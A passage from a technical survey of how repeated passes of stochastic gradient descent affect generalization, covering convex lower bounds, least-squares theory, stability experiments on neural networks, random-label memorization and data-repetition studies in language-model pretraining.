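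Their lower bound for gradient descent, √(ηT/n^1.5), covers the range in between, including runs whose steps are so small that η√T is negligible. For n = 10,000 and ignoring constants, it is 0.01 at ηT = 100, 0.1 at ηT = 10,000 and 1 at ηT = 1 million. The stability bound includes the term ηT/n, which is already 1 at ηT = 10,000. Livni had asked whether gradient descent can still generalize in high dimension when ηT is of order n, where the stability bound gives no guarantee. The new bound leaves this possible, since it is only n^(−1/4) at ηT = n, but it rules out generalization when ηT is of order n^1.5.

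### Open questions

The theorem of Vansover-Hager and colleagues applies only from the end of the second pass, so it leaves open what happens during that pass. Their construction gives a partial answer for the final model. With larger blocks, SGD can finish its walk towards u₀ in m steps instead of n/3, and the excess risk is then about η√m/16. The final model can therefore start to deteriorate as soon as the second pass begins, with excess risk that grows like the square root of the number of repeated steps. This doesn't settle how fast the average of the models can deteriorate, because the good models from the first pass still carry most of the weight in it.

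Koren and colleagues also ask whether the same damage can occur under uniform convergence, where the empirical and population risks are close for all models at once. Linear predictors with bounded parameters and a Lipschitz loss, such as the hinge loss, have this property, and with-replacement SGD avoids the damage on them. If L = 1, the parameters stay in the unit ball and n = 10,000, a standard bound limits the expected gap between the two risks to 0.02 for every model the method could return. The optimization error of the average model at η = 0.01 is at most 0.0075 after two passes and never rises above 0.01 after the first, so the excess risk stays below 0.03 for any number of passes. For shuffled SGD, they cite a 2016 bound by Ohad Shamir on the optimization error, of order 1/√(nK). Combined with uniform convergence, this bound rules out the damage for shuffled SGD too, at least for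 the step sizes it covers.

For smooth losses, a second pass cannot ruin the model, because the stability argument keeps the excess risk below 0.03 after two passes at η = 0.01. It is less clear whether the risk can actually keep growing with the number of passes, as that bound allows. The earlier lower bounds for smooth losses let the parameters, and so the losses, grow without limit, and Vansover-Hager and colleagues object that such problems are not learnable in general. The bent coin loss w²/(2ηT) + zw illustrates the objection. For ten passes at η = 0.01, no model in the unit ball has an excess risk above 0.0005 on this loss, so projecting onto the ball removes the damage.

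Lei and colleagues' 2026 guarantee holds for any number of passes, but it requires the step size to shrink as the number of passes grows, so it doesn't settle what happens when the step size stays at its single-pass value. Burla and Livni state that their lower bounds do not apply to smooth losses and list the smooth case as an important open problem.

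## Problems in which more passes provably help

Least squares is where theorists can best tell whether extra passes help, because they can calculate the risk closely instead of bounding its worst case. The loss on an input x with label y is ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)². Its gradient is linear in w, so theorists can follow the average path of SGD exactly, even when SGD reuses examples.

### Bias and variance, pass by pass

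Suppose a model has to estimate 1,000 unknown quantities, and the training set contains ten noisy measurements of each, 10,000 examples in all. The true values have a mean square of 1, and the noise has variance 4. All estimates start at zero. With η = 0.05, each step of SGD moves one estimate 5% of the way towards a measurement. SGD uses the measurements in the same order in every pass.

One pass makes ten such moves per quantity, which leaves the average estimate short of the true value by 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. After K passes, the shortfall is about 0.6ᴷ of the true value. This shortfall causes the bias part of the excess risk, and measurement noise in the estimates causes the variance part.

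| Passes | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.033 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.148 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.126 | 0.149 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.174 | 0.177 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.202 | 0.202 |

The second pass removes more bias than it adds variance, but each later pass adds more variance than it removes bias. As the number of passes grows, the excess risk levels off at 0.204. This is slightly worse than the 0.2 from averaging the ten measurements of each quantity, because SGD gives more weight to measurements that come late in a pass.

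A single pass with a larger step size, η = 0.1, would have done nearly as well, with an excess risk of 0.153. The second pass in the table mostly makes up for a step size that is too small.

Lin and Rosasco (2016), in *Optimal Rates for Multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Methods*, proved that the number of passes can control overfitting in this way for least squares in general. They fix η at order 1/n and choose only when to stop. If the best predictor has a finite norm and nothing more is known about the problem, their bound on the excess risk after K passes is of order

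1/K + K²/n^1.5

ignoring logarithms. For n = 10,000, this is 1 after one pass, 0.1 after ten, 0.02 after a hundred and 1 again after a thousand. The best stopping point depends on unknown properties of the data, but a held-out validation set can find it without worsening the rate.

SGD stopped at the right point matches ridge regression, which minimizes the empirical risk plus a penalty on the squared length of w. But a single pass with η of order 1/√n reaches the same order of excess risk here. Lin and Rosasco's optimal rates all apply to problems for which theorists already knew an equally good single-pass method.

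### Problems too hard for one pass

A larger step size η can't always replace a second pass, because SGD diverges if η is much larger than 1/‖x‖². If the inputs have length about 1, the step sizes in one pass over n examples add up to at most order n, which may not be enough for SGD to reach a good solution.

Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the curvatures of the loss along separate directions in parameter space, and let s be the sum of the step sizes so far. In direction i, a fraction of about exp(−λᵢs) of the initial gap to the minimizer remains. Gradient descent has therefore learned the directions with λᵢ well above 1/s and barely moved in those with λᵢ well below 1/s. Each learned direction adds about σ²/(2n) of variance to the excess risk, where σ² is the variance of the label noise, and each direction in which gradient descent has barely moved keeps about its initial share of the excess risk.

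Now suppose that λᵢ = i^(−a) and that direction i starts with an excess risk of i^(−b), where a and b are both greater than 1. Then:

1. SGD has learned about s^(1/a) directions, so the variance is of order s^(1/a)/n.
2. The remaining directions add up to a bias of order s^(−(b−1)/a).
3. The two are equal at s = n^(a/b), where both are of order n^(−(b−1)/b).

If a is at most b, one pass with a suitable step size reaches the optimum. If a is greater than b, the best s is larger than n, so one pass stops too early and has an excess risk of order n^(−(b−1)/a). Reaching the optimum then takes about n^(a/b−1) passes.

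Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, made this argument rigorous for Gaussian inputs, sampling with replacement and step sizes that shrink during training. Their model has M parameters and is trained on a random M-dimensional projection of the inputs, which adds a term of order M^(1−b) to the excess risk. Until the number of passes reaches about n^(a/b−1), the rest of the excess risk depends, up to logarithmic factors, only on the total number of steps, as if every example were new.

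Ignoring constants, the tuned number of passes for a = 2, b = 1.5 and n = 10,000 is about 22, which lowers the excess risk from 0.1 after one pass to 0.046. In simulations with these values of a and b, the excess risk fell with n at close to the predicted rates, n^(−0.25) for one pass and n^(−0.33) for the tuned number. When b lies between a and a + 1, extra passes don't improve the rate.

Reusing data also reduces the number of examples needed to get the best rate from a fixed amount of computation. For a budget of C = (number of steps) × (number of parameters), Lin and colleagues find the same best rate with one pass or several, but one pass needs C^(a/(a+1)) examples and several passes need only C^(b/(a+1)). With the same a and b and a budget of 10¹², one pass needs 100 million examples and several passes need 1 million.

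The distinction between easy and hard problems comes from Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2018), in *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems*. They describe a problem by two numbers. The first, α, is the rate at which the curvatures shrink, like a above. The second, r, measures how much of the best predictor lies in directions of low curvature, and a smaller r means more. A problem is hard if

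r ≤ (α − 1)/(2α)

which is the condition a ≥ b in other notation, with b = 2rα + 1. For hard problems, the best single-pass guarantee is of order n^(−2r), and the best step size for it doesn't shrink with n, because SGD needs the longest steps it can safely take. With step size 1/(4R²), where R bounds the length of the inputs, and n^(α/(2rα+1)) steps in total, the average model reaches the order n^(−2rα/(2rα+1)).

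That order is optimal under a further condition that limits how sharply the model's functions can peak. If the condition fails, several passes may still improve on the best known rate for one pass, but nobody knows whether the resulting rate is optimal. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues compared only upper bounds, but the lower bounds in the 2025 paper show that single-pass SGD is slower, at least with its step-size schedule.

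Kernel methods, which fit a linear model on a large or infinite set of fixed functions of the input, give concrete examples of hard problems. If the input has d dimensions, the target function has s derivatives and the model's functions have m, the problem is hard when m exceeds s + d/2. The model's functions are then much smoother than the target, and the loss has very little curvature in the rapidly varying directions needed to fit it. With d = 1, s = 1, m = 2 and 10,000 examples, the formulas give an excess risk of 0.01 after one pass and 0.002 after about 22, again ignoring constants.

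Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues checked how the best number of steps scales with the number of examples, n, on artificial data with n from 100 to 1,000. It grew in proportion to n in the two easy problems, and at close to the predicted rates, n^1.25 and n^1.5, in the two hard ones. They warn that their theorem gives bounds, so the pass counts it suggests need not be the best ones.

Their real-data example is less clear-cut. For linear regression on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, they estimated α = 1.7 and r = 0.18, which puts r just below the threshold of about 0.21. The best number of passes rose with the number of examples, as expected for a hard problem. But with these estimates the formula gives only about n^0.05 passes, which is less than two even for 60,000 examples. A small error in either estimate could change the classification from hard to easy.

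### The cost of sampling one example at a time

Extra passes over a least-squares problem bring SGD close to full-batch gradient descent, and Zou, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime*, worked out the exact difference. For a model flexible enough to fit every training example, sampling with replacement and the same η and number of steps for both methods,

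expected excess risk of SGD = excess risk of full-batch gradient descent + fluctuation error

and the fluctuation error is never negative.

Since the gradient is linear in w, averaging the SGD iterates over the random draws gives exactly the path of full-batch gradient descent. The excess risk is quadratic, so its average over the draws equals its value at the average iterate plus a nonnegative term for the spread of the iterates, which is the fluctuation error. In this setting, the expected risk of SGD is therefore never lower than the risk of full-batch gradient descent after the same number of steps.

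SGD still needs less computation than full-batch gradient descent. If the curvatures fall like i^(−2) and n = 10,000, full-batch gradient descent needs about n steps, and thus n² = 100 million gradients, to reach an excess risk of order 1/√n. SGD needs smaller steps to limit the fluctuation error, and it takes about n^1.5 of them, which is 1 million gradients or 100 passes. Both figures come from upper bounds and omit constants and logarithms. Zou and colleagues give no matching lower bound for SGD.

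Their bound also covers endless training with a constant step size, where the earlier least-squares bounds become vacuous. For curvatures of 1/(i log²(i + 1)), the excess risk after unlimited steps still goes to zero as n grows, but only at the rate 1/log n. Stopping at a suitable time lowers the part due to label noise to order 1/log² n. For 10,000 examples, with every constant set to 1, these rates give 0.11 without early stopping and 0.012 with it. Training a linear model until it fits noisy labels perfectly can thus be harmless as n grows, but stopping earlier is better.

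### Steep and shallow directions

Extra passes help in another way when the model has finitely many parameters and the loss has no flat directions. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies shuffled SGD with a constant step size on such problems and measures the excess risk of the last model.

To learn the shallowest direction, whose curvature is λ_min, the steps must add up to order log T/λ_min. In one pass, that forces η to be fairly long, which amplifies the noise in the steep directions, as in the preconditioning example. Spreading the same total over several passes allows a smaller η. With the best step size for each K, the excess risk for n examples is approximately

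- σ² tr(H)/(8λ_min) · log(Kn)/(Kn) if K is much smaller than log n
- σ²d/(2n) if K is much larger than log n

where d is the number of parameters and tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures. In the first case, K passes are worth K times as much new data. In the second, the error doesn't depend on K at all, and matching it in one pass would take tr(H) log n/(4λ_min d) times as many examples.

Suppose half of 100 directions have curvature 1, the other half have 0.01, and n = 10,000. The formulas give 0.58σ² for one pass and 0.005σ² for many, a gap equivalent to about 116 times the data. These numbers only illustrate the formulas, which hold in the limit of large n. The theorem also requires K to be at most of order n^0.1. Ignoring constants, K can exceed log n only when n is above roughly 3 × 10¹⁵.

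Shrinking step sizes remove the logarithm but not the dependence on curvature. Yan and colleagues state that with polynomially shrinking steps, the last model of a single pass has an excess risk of at least order κσ²d/n, where κ is the condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest. A schedule of this kind reaches σ²d/(2n) for any κ in the limit of infinitely many passes. The lower bound can't hold with the same constant for every set of curvatures, because the noise scales with tr(H)/λ_min rather than κd. The two are close when many directions are steep, but tr(H)/λ_min is much smaller when only one is.

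Averaging also removes much of the advantage of more passes. Francis Bach and Eric Moulines proved in 2013 that if SGD makes one pass with a constant step size and returns the average of its models, its excess risk is of order σ²d/n + ‖w⋆‖²/(ηn), in which the condition number doesn't appear. The single-pass penalty that Yan and colleagues prove therefore comes from returning the last model instead of the average.

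Their other theorem covers data in which each example contains a single feature and the features follow a power law, as words do in natural language. The labels have no noise. Feature i appears with probability proportional to i^(−(a−b)) and has a squared size of i^(−b), where b is positive and a − b is greater than 1. Each repeated pass reduces the error about as much as a pass over new data would, until the number of passes reaches order n^(b/(a−b)). Further passes don't help, because the remaining error comes from features too rare to appear in the training set. Larger data sets contain more of the rare features, so SGD can benefit from more passes over them.

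### Beyond least squares

For convex problems in general, extra passes can be catastrophic, so a useful multi-pass method needs a safeguard. Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021), in *SGD*, use a validation set:

1. Split the data into two halves.
2. Run k passes over the first half in a fixed order, with step size 1/√(nj) in pass j.
3. After each pass, save the average of all models so far.
4. Return the saved model with the lowest loss on the second half.

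The average from the first pass is one of the candidates, so the result is worse than a single pass over n/2 examples by at most order 1/√n, up to logarithms. If losses lie between 0 and 1, choosing among ten candidates with 5,000 validation examples adds at most about 0.015 to the expected risk. Halving the data also raises the single-pass guarantee from 0.01 to about 0.014 in the running example. The proof requires only the population risk to be convex, not the loss on each example.

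This safeguard would also work on the problems studied by Vansover-Hager and colleagues, because the validation loss rises there even though the training loss does not.

Kale and colleagues also construct a problem on which extra passes help. Single-pass SGD has an excess risk of at least order 1/√n for every step size, while their k-pass method reaches order 1/√(nk). Part of the loss is a convex function, the same for every example, that any gradient method needs many steps to minimize. Extra passes provide those steps, and reusing examples does no harm to this part. The rest of each example consists of k independent pieces, and a control parameter that rises at every step exposes only one piece per pass, so every pass uses new information. The problem is artificial, but it shows that making the best use of n examples can take more than n steps.

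The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition allows some non-convex losses. It requires that, for some μ > 0 and every w,

F_S(w) − min F_S ≤ ‖∇F_S(w)‖²/(2μ)

so the gradient can be small only where the empirical risk is almost as low as it can get. The function x² + 3 sin² x satisfies it without being convex. So does the empirical risk in least squares, even with more parameters than examples, with μ equal to the smallest nonzero curvature.

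The condition limits how much one example matters at the end of training. Suppose a model minimizes the empirical risk F_S and we replace one training example. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, the gradient of the new empirical risk at that model has norm at most 2L/n. The condition then implies that the new empirical risk has a minimizer within 2L/(μn) of the old one, so the two minimizers' losses on any example differ by at most 2L²/(μn). This matches the stability bound for strongly convex losses, although a full proof must also account for other minimizers that SGD might reach.

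Lei and Ying proved in 2021, for smooth losses and without assuming bounded gradients, that the generalization gap under this condition is at most of order 1/(μn) plus the optimization error. Extra passes reduce the optimization error but don't change the 1/(μn) term, which is about 0.01 before constants when μ = 0.01 and n = 10,000. Because this is an upper bound, it shows that long training is safe here but not that the risk keeps falling. For a large model, μ can be tiny, which makes the bound vacuous.

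### Why the constructed failures do not apply here

The failures in the previous section happen only when SGD moves in a direction that doesn't increase the training loss. SGD can't do this in least squares. Every step adds a multiple of a training input to w, so a run that starts at zero never moves orthogonally to all of the inputs. Without kinks to push the model in such a direction, the main danger of extra passes is fitting label noise, and the table at the start of this section shows how gradually that can happen.

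The theorems also cover different problems. The constructed failures are worst cases among convex problems, while the least-squares results hold for problems with particular curvatures and a well-chosen number of passes. The least-squares results don't rule out harm from training longer, and in Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues' experiments, test error rose again once SGD passed the best number of steps.

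Hard problems also do not contradict the optimality of a single pass, which holds for a given distance D from the starting point to the best model. Every hard problem has r below 1/2, and in the power-law example the best predictor has infinite norm when r is 1/2 or less. D is then infinite, so the single-pass guarantee is vacuous. With finitely many parameters, D is finite but can be so large that one pass of safe steps ends far from the best model.

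## Experiments that measure how much one training example changes a network

Theorists can calculate the effect of extra passes for least squares, but not for neural networks. Worst-case theory also gives little information about neural networks, because with constant step sizes ε can be close to 1 after a single pass. Researchers can still swap one training example, retrain the network and measure what changes.

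### Twin runs

Hardt and colleagues ran this experiment in the same paper as their theorems. They removed a random example from the training set and called the rest S. To make S′, they replaced a random member of S with the removed example. They then trained one copy of a network on S and another on S′ with the same random seed. They recorded the distance between the two copies, layer by layer, every 100 updates, and the training and test errors after every pass.

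They used four data sets, each with its own network:

- MNIST: a small network with two convolutional layers, trained on batches of 60 images
- CIFAR-10: a network with three convolutional layers, trained for up to 60 passes with constant step sizes and without weight decay, data augmentation or dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training)
- ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: AlexNet, an image-recognition network that needed all three of those techniques to perform reasonably
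- Penn Treebank, a text collection with 929,000 training words: a recurrent network that predicts the next word

Halving the step size roughly halved the generalization gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10. This held for both classification error and cross-entropy, the training loss. The stability bound for smooth convex losses, 2L²ηK, is also proportional to the step size η. But with a smaller step size, a network also fits its training set less closely after the same number of passes, which may account for part of the smaller gap.

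The distance between the two copies grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth. Hardt and colleagues concluded that their bounds are pessimistic.

The distance and the generalization gap often rose together, but both tend to grow as training continues, so this doesn't show that the distance determines the gap.

The timing of the swap mattered most on ImageNet. When SGD used the swapped example at the start of each pass, the copies moved apart considerably faster than when it used the example at the end. This fits the first-encounter argument, in which an example has less effect if SGD first uses it late. In a separate comparison of AlexNets of different sizes, step size affected the gap much more than network size did.

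These experiments can show that ε is large but not that it is small, because they swap examples at random and the worst swap may be extremely unlikely, as in the two-valley example.

Swapping random training examples is more informative about the expected generalization gap than about uniform stability, because the expected gap equals the average effect of a swap on the loss at the swapped example. Hardt and colleagues instead measured the distance between the parameters of networks trained with and without the swap, but networks with very different parameters can make similar predictions.

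### Changing one weight instead of one example

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment on newer networks in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network up to some point, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Both copies then finished training on the same batches with the same random choices. The researchers measured the loss barrier between the copies, which is how far the training loss rises above the copies' own losses along the straight line between their weights. A barrier means the copies ended up in different valleys of the loss.

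Changing a single weight at the start of training produced a barrier in ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. The same change after 0.5% of training had a much smaller effect. In the second half of training, only a change of about 10% of the initial weight scale produced any barrier.

An example that SGD uses in the first few steps changes many weights slightly, so it would probably separate the copies too. If the sensitive period were the first 0.5% of a 60-pass run, it would cover the first 0.3 passes, and about 30% of random shuffles would place a given example within it.

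As in the twin runs, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially. It followed nearly the same curve for tiny and large initial changes, whereas near a fixed point of a linear system it would be proportional to the initial change. The copies may separate quickly and then drift apart more slowly, so the lack of exponential growth is weak evidence of stability.

The separation also does not imply a large generalization gap. Kwok and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of two copies of ResNet-20 worked better the more their internal representations differed, which suggests that the copies make different mistakes. Such differences matter for uniform stability, which depends on the worst test example. They can cancel in the expected gap, which measures only how much training on an example improves the network's performance on that example, on average.

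Larger batches and a longer warm-up, during which the step size rises from a small value, made training less sensitive. Adam and weight decay made it more sensitive. The weight decay result contrasts with the non-convex theorem, in which weight decay reduces the growth factor. Under the theorem's 1/t schedule, the steps are also largest at the start, when these networks are most sensitive.

Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned pre-trained models, including billion-parameter OLMo language models on mathematics problems. Pre-trained networks were generally orders of magnitude less sensitive than randomly initialized ones, but more pre-training did not always help. Among BERT models pre-trained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, the one with the most pre-training had the largest barriers on two of the language tasks. In the fine-tuned language models, the parameter distance between copies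 had little or no correlation with the barrier, so it may be a poorer guide for language models than it was for Hardt and colleagues' networks.

### Networks that fit random labels

A simpler experiment gives a lower bound on ε without any twin runs. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one of the ten classes and trained standard networks on the result, using the same step-size schedule as for the true labels. The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing.

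The table gives the gap in classification error, which counts a wrong prediction as 1 and a right one as 0. These networks were trained without weight decay or data augmentation.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Gap, true labels | Gap, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 0.24 | 0.90 |
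| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 0.49 | 0.89 |

This is a problem for uniform stability as an explanation of why networks generalize:

1. For a given network, schedule, loss and number of training examples, ε is one number. It is a maximum over all data sets, so it does not depend on which labels the training set has.
2. Images with random labels are also independent draws from a distribution, so the expected gap on them is at most ε.
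3. That gap is about 0.90, so ε is at least about 0.90.
4. Every valid uniform stability bound for this procedure is therefore at least 0.90 for the true labels too, although the small Inception network's actual gap there is 0.14.

This conclusion is about ε itself, not a possibly loose bound on it, so a better proof cannot avoid it. We can also use the figures to estimate the average effect of one example, through the exact identity for the expected gap. Including an image in the training set lowers the small Inception network's error rate on that image by about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels.

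The result also holds on larger data sets and for some networks trained with regularization. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million random labels from 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy without regularization and about 90% with it. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels with weight decay. The small AlexNet did not, so the experiment gives no lower bound on ε for that network with weight decay.

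Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also randomized only a fraction of the labels. As that fraction grew, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily towards 90%, so one training procedure can produce a wide range of generalization gaps that a single ε cannot distinguish. Their 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, turned the experiment into a general test, under which a measure that is the same for true and random labels cannot explain why networks generalize on the true ones. In 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* still used these results to introduce what it calls the generalization puzzle.

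### Claims about short training only

One reply to this objection is to use uniform stability only for runs too short to memorize random labels, since ε depends on the number of steps. In the experiments, networks began to fit random labels only after several passes. If a ten-class procedure had an ε of 0.1 for classification error, its expected training accuracy on random labels would be at most 20%, which is easy to check.

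With realistic constants, however, the theorems cover very little training. Kuzborskij and Lampert estimated L and β for an 18,000-parameter network on MNIST by recording the largest gradient and curvature during training, and obtained L of about 79 and β of about 1,692. With step sizes c/t, keeping βc at 1 then requires c of about 0.0006. For 100 passes over 60,000 examples, Hardt and colleagues' formula gives a nonvacuous bound of about 0.22. But the 6 million step sizes add up to less than 0.01, so the whole run can move the weights no farther than a single step at η = 0.01 could.

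Hardt and Recht co-wrote the stability paper and later the random-label paper, in which they and their co-authors called the earlier paper's non-convex analysis rather pessimistic because it allows only a few passes.

### Measures that depend on the data

The other approach is to replace uniform stability with a quantity that depends on the data. On Kuzborskij and Lampert's MNIST network, their average-case bound was about ten times smaller than the uniform bound, and even smaller when training began from a partly trained network.

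These figures are estimates, not guarantees. The largest gradient and curvature seen during a run may be smaller than the true L and β. For the β in the experiments and a run of more than 1,000 steps, the theorem's limit on c is also below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the experiments used c = 0.001, more than two million times that limit. The bound also contains the trained model's expected risk, and anyone who can estimate that from held-out data can estimate the generalization gap directly.

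Other bounds do distinguish true from random labels. In *Understanding Generalization Error of SGD in Nonconvex Optimization*, Zhou, Liang and Zhang (2018) express stability through the variance of the gradients. They report that this accounts for the effect of random labels in their experiments. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) covers training that adds random noise to its updates. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs, its bound was larger for networks trained on corrupted labels, and its curve was shaped similarly to that of the true generalization gap.

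Matching the shape of the measured generalization curve is weaker evidence for a bound than matching its values. A bound can track the amount of label noise and still scale wrongly with the number of examples. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), a review, described Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound as remarkably tight but limited to one pass. The review identified no study that had checked how the other data-dependent stability bounds change with the number of examples when SGD makes many passes.

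More recent work tries to calculate the effect of swapping one training example in a particular training run. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) does this for training in continuous time. It splits the change in a test prediction into the effect of the replaced example's initial gradient and the change in how training carries gradients over to test predictions.

### Certificates for actual training runs

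Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use software verification methods to bound the effect of swaps without assuming values for L or β. In the version that averages over test examples, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a number of swaps, k. At every training step, calculate an interval for each weight that is guaranteed to contain its value for every data set that differs from S in at most k examples.
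2. Pass a held-out example through the network using these intervals as weights. The result is a guaranteed range for its loss, and the width of that range limits how much the swaps can change the loss.
3. Average the widths over a validation set and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Repeat this for several values of k and combine the results.

Considering only one swap is not enough, because a certificate for one data set does not bound the expected gap over all data sets. The combined value B is therefore the largest stability bound over all numbers of swaps k, after multiplying each bound by e^(−bk) for a chosen b > 0. With probability at least 1 − p over the draw of S,

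**expected gap ≤ B · exp(b√(n log(1/p)/2) + nb²/8)**

For b = 1/√n and p = 0.05, the exponential factor is 3.85. With n = 500, a data set that differs from S in 22 examples gets a weight of 0.37, so the method has to account for many swaps at once. If the stability bound grows in proportion to the number of swaps, the final result is about 33 times the bound for a single swap.

This weighting offers a response to the random-label objection. Randomizing the labels in a two-class problem with 500 examples changes about 250 of them, and the resulting data set gets a weight of only about 0.00001. A procedure that can memorize random labels may therefore still have a small certificate on the true labels.

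Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on small classifiers:

| Task | What they trained | Training examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfmoons (two interlocking crescents of points) | A network with 16 hidden units | 25 to 3,200 | 10 to 2,500 |
| MNIST, odd or even digit | One hidden layer of 4 to 32 units on 50 principal components | 500 | 10 to 1,000 |
| ImageNet, animal or not | One to five hidden layers of 16 units on features from a frozen ResNet-18 | 500 | 10 to 1,000 |
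| Hate speech on Twitter | One hidden layer of 16 units on embeddings from frozen Gemma, Qwen and Llama language models | 500 | 5 to 400 |

They plot the bounds but give no table of their values, and describe them as orders of magnitude tighter than other bounds that are guaranteed to hold. On the halfmoons data, Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound with estimated constants repeatedly fell below the true gap, so it was not a valid bound there.

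For 500 examples, 100 training steps and 100 values of k, the computation took between 2.0 seconds for the language-model classifiers and 3.5 seconds for the worst-case version on halfmoons. The experiments ran on two NVIDIA L40 graphics processors.

The training runs are also very limited. With a step size of 0.05 and gradients clipped at 0.1, no weight can move by more than 0.5 in 100 steps. The intervals always contain the true weights, but they widen with longer training and deeper networks, and the bound can eventually become vacuous. A smaller certificate may therefore come from tighter intervals rather than better generalization.

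The sampling margin alone is 3.9% of the certified range of the loss, with 500 validation examples, 95% confidence in that step and 100 values of k. The factor of 3.85 raises this to 15%, so the averaged certificate for the language-model classifiers cannot be below 15% of the range, even if the swaps have no effect. Testing the trained classifier on the same 500 examples estimates its population risk to within about 5.5% of the range, with 95% confidence. The certificate instead bounds the expected gap of the training procedure over all training sets of that size, which a test of one trained model cannot do.

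A second theorem bounds the gap for the particular training set used, but it is much looser. For n = 500 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 56 times the largest change in loss on any example that replacing the entire training set can cause. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if that change is less than 0.018, which would mean the network had learned almost nothing from its data.

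For the language models, the certificates cover only the small classifier on top of the frozen model. They treat the frozen model as fixed, so the guarantee holds only if that model was not trained on the same examples.

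## Experiments that compare repeated data with new data

To test whether a model would have done better on new data, researchers train it twice for the same number of steps. The streamed run uses new examples at every step, and the repeated run makes K passes over a fixed set of n examples. Both runs take the same amount of computation, so the difference between their held-out losses shows the effect of reusing data. Swapping one training example doesn't measure this effect, only how much that example matters.

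When no more data is available, a different comparison matters: one pass over n examples against K passes over the same n. Repeated passes often do better than a single pass over the same data but still worse than a streamed run on new data.

### Early results

In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Preetum Nakkiran, Behnam Neyshabur and Hanie Sedghi (2020) compared image classifiers trained on repeated images with classifiers trained only on new ones. CIFAR-10 is too small for a long run without repeats, so they used a generative model to produce millions of similar images. One copy of each network made 100 passes over 50,000 images, and another made one pass over 5 million. On images outside the training set, the two copies gave nearly the same probability to wrong classes until the first had almost fitted its training set. The first copy had a large generalization gap, but the second did hardly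 any better on images outside the training set, so a large gap is not evidence that reusing data made the classifier worse.

Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that about four passes over a text were nearly as good as the same amount of new text. They fitted a formula in which K passes over n tokens count as

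n · (1 + 15.4 · (1 − e^(−(K−1)/15.4)))

new tokens. Four passes count as 3.7 passes over new text, sixteen count as 10.6, and no number of passes counts as more than 16.4.

Under this formula, the value of repetition does not depend on n, and an extra pass never raises the loss. Later experiments contradict both predictions. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most overfitted runs from their fit.

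### What a repeated token is worth

Yan and colleagues used a language model to test their least-squares theory's prediction that larger data sets can usefully be repeated more times. They trained a 331-million-parameter model for 100 passes on each of five sets of web text, ranging from 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens. As a control, they trained the same model for one pass on 200 billion new tokens. For each stage of a repeated run, they looked up how many new tokens the control run needed to reach the same validation loss.

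For about the first five passes, a repeated pass was worth nearly as much as a pass over new text. They then located the point at which K passes became worth less than 0.75K passes over new text, and fitted it with

K ≈ 0.80 log n + 5.21

where n is in billions of tokens. If log is the natural logarithm, as in their theory, this is about four passes for 0.2 billion tokens and almost six for 2 billion. These runs used a constant step size. When training ended with a pass of shrinking steps, as is common in practice, the coefficient of log n rose to 2.35. Both fits cover only a tenfold range of n.

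Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, made both comparisons, with new data and with a single pass over the same data. Their main grid has 175 runs, with models of 23 to 361 million parameters, one to sixteen passes, and 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. Suppose that K passes over n tokens reach the loss that one pass over n′ new tokens would reach. The average value of a repeated token is then

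(n′ − n)/(Kn − n)

which is 1 if repeated tokens are as good as new ones and 0 if they are worthless.

A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new tokens. Over eight passes, the average value fell to zero or below with 5 tokens per parameter, but only to about 0.65 with 300. The average fell to one half after four to five passes with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes with 300.

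The two studies roughly agree, which is encouraging because they used different text, optimizers and regularization. Chai and Xiong's fitted formula gives a half-value point of about seven passes for the model Yan and colleagues used with 1 billion tokens. Yan and colleagues' threshold is 5.2 passes, where a repeated token is still worth about 0.7 of a new one on average.

### When more passes raise the loss

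Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens. With too many passes, the validation loss of a 300-million-parameter model rose while its training loss kept falling. Larger models didn't solve the problem. Even with the number of passes tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best validation loss with standard settings was 3.75. (This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so lowering it by 0.1 raises that probability by about 10%.)

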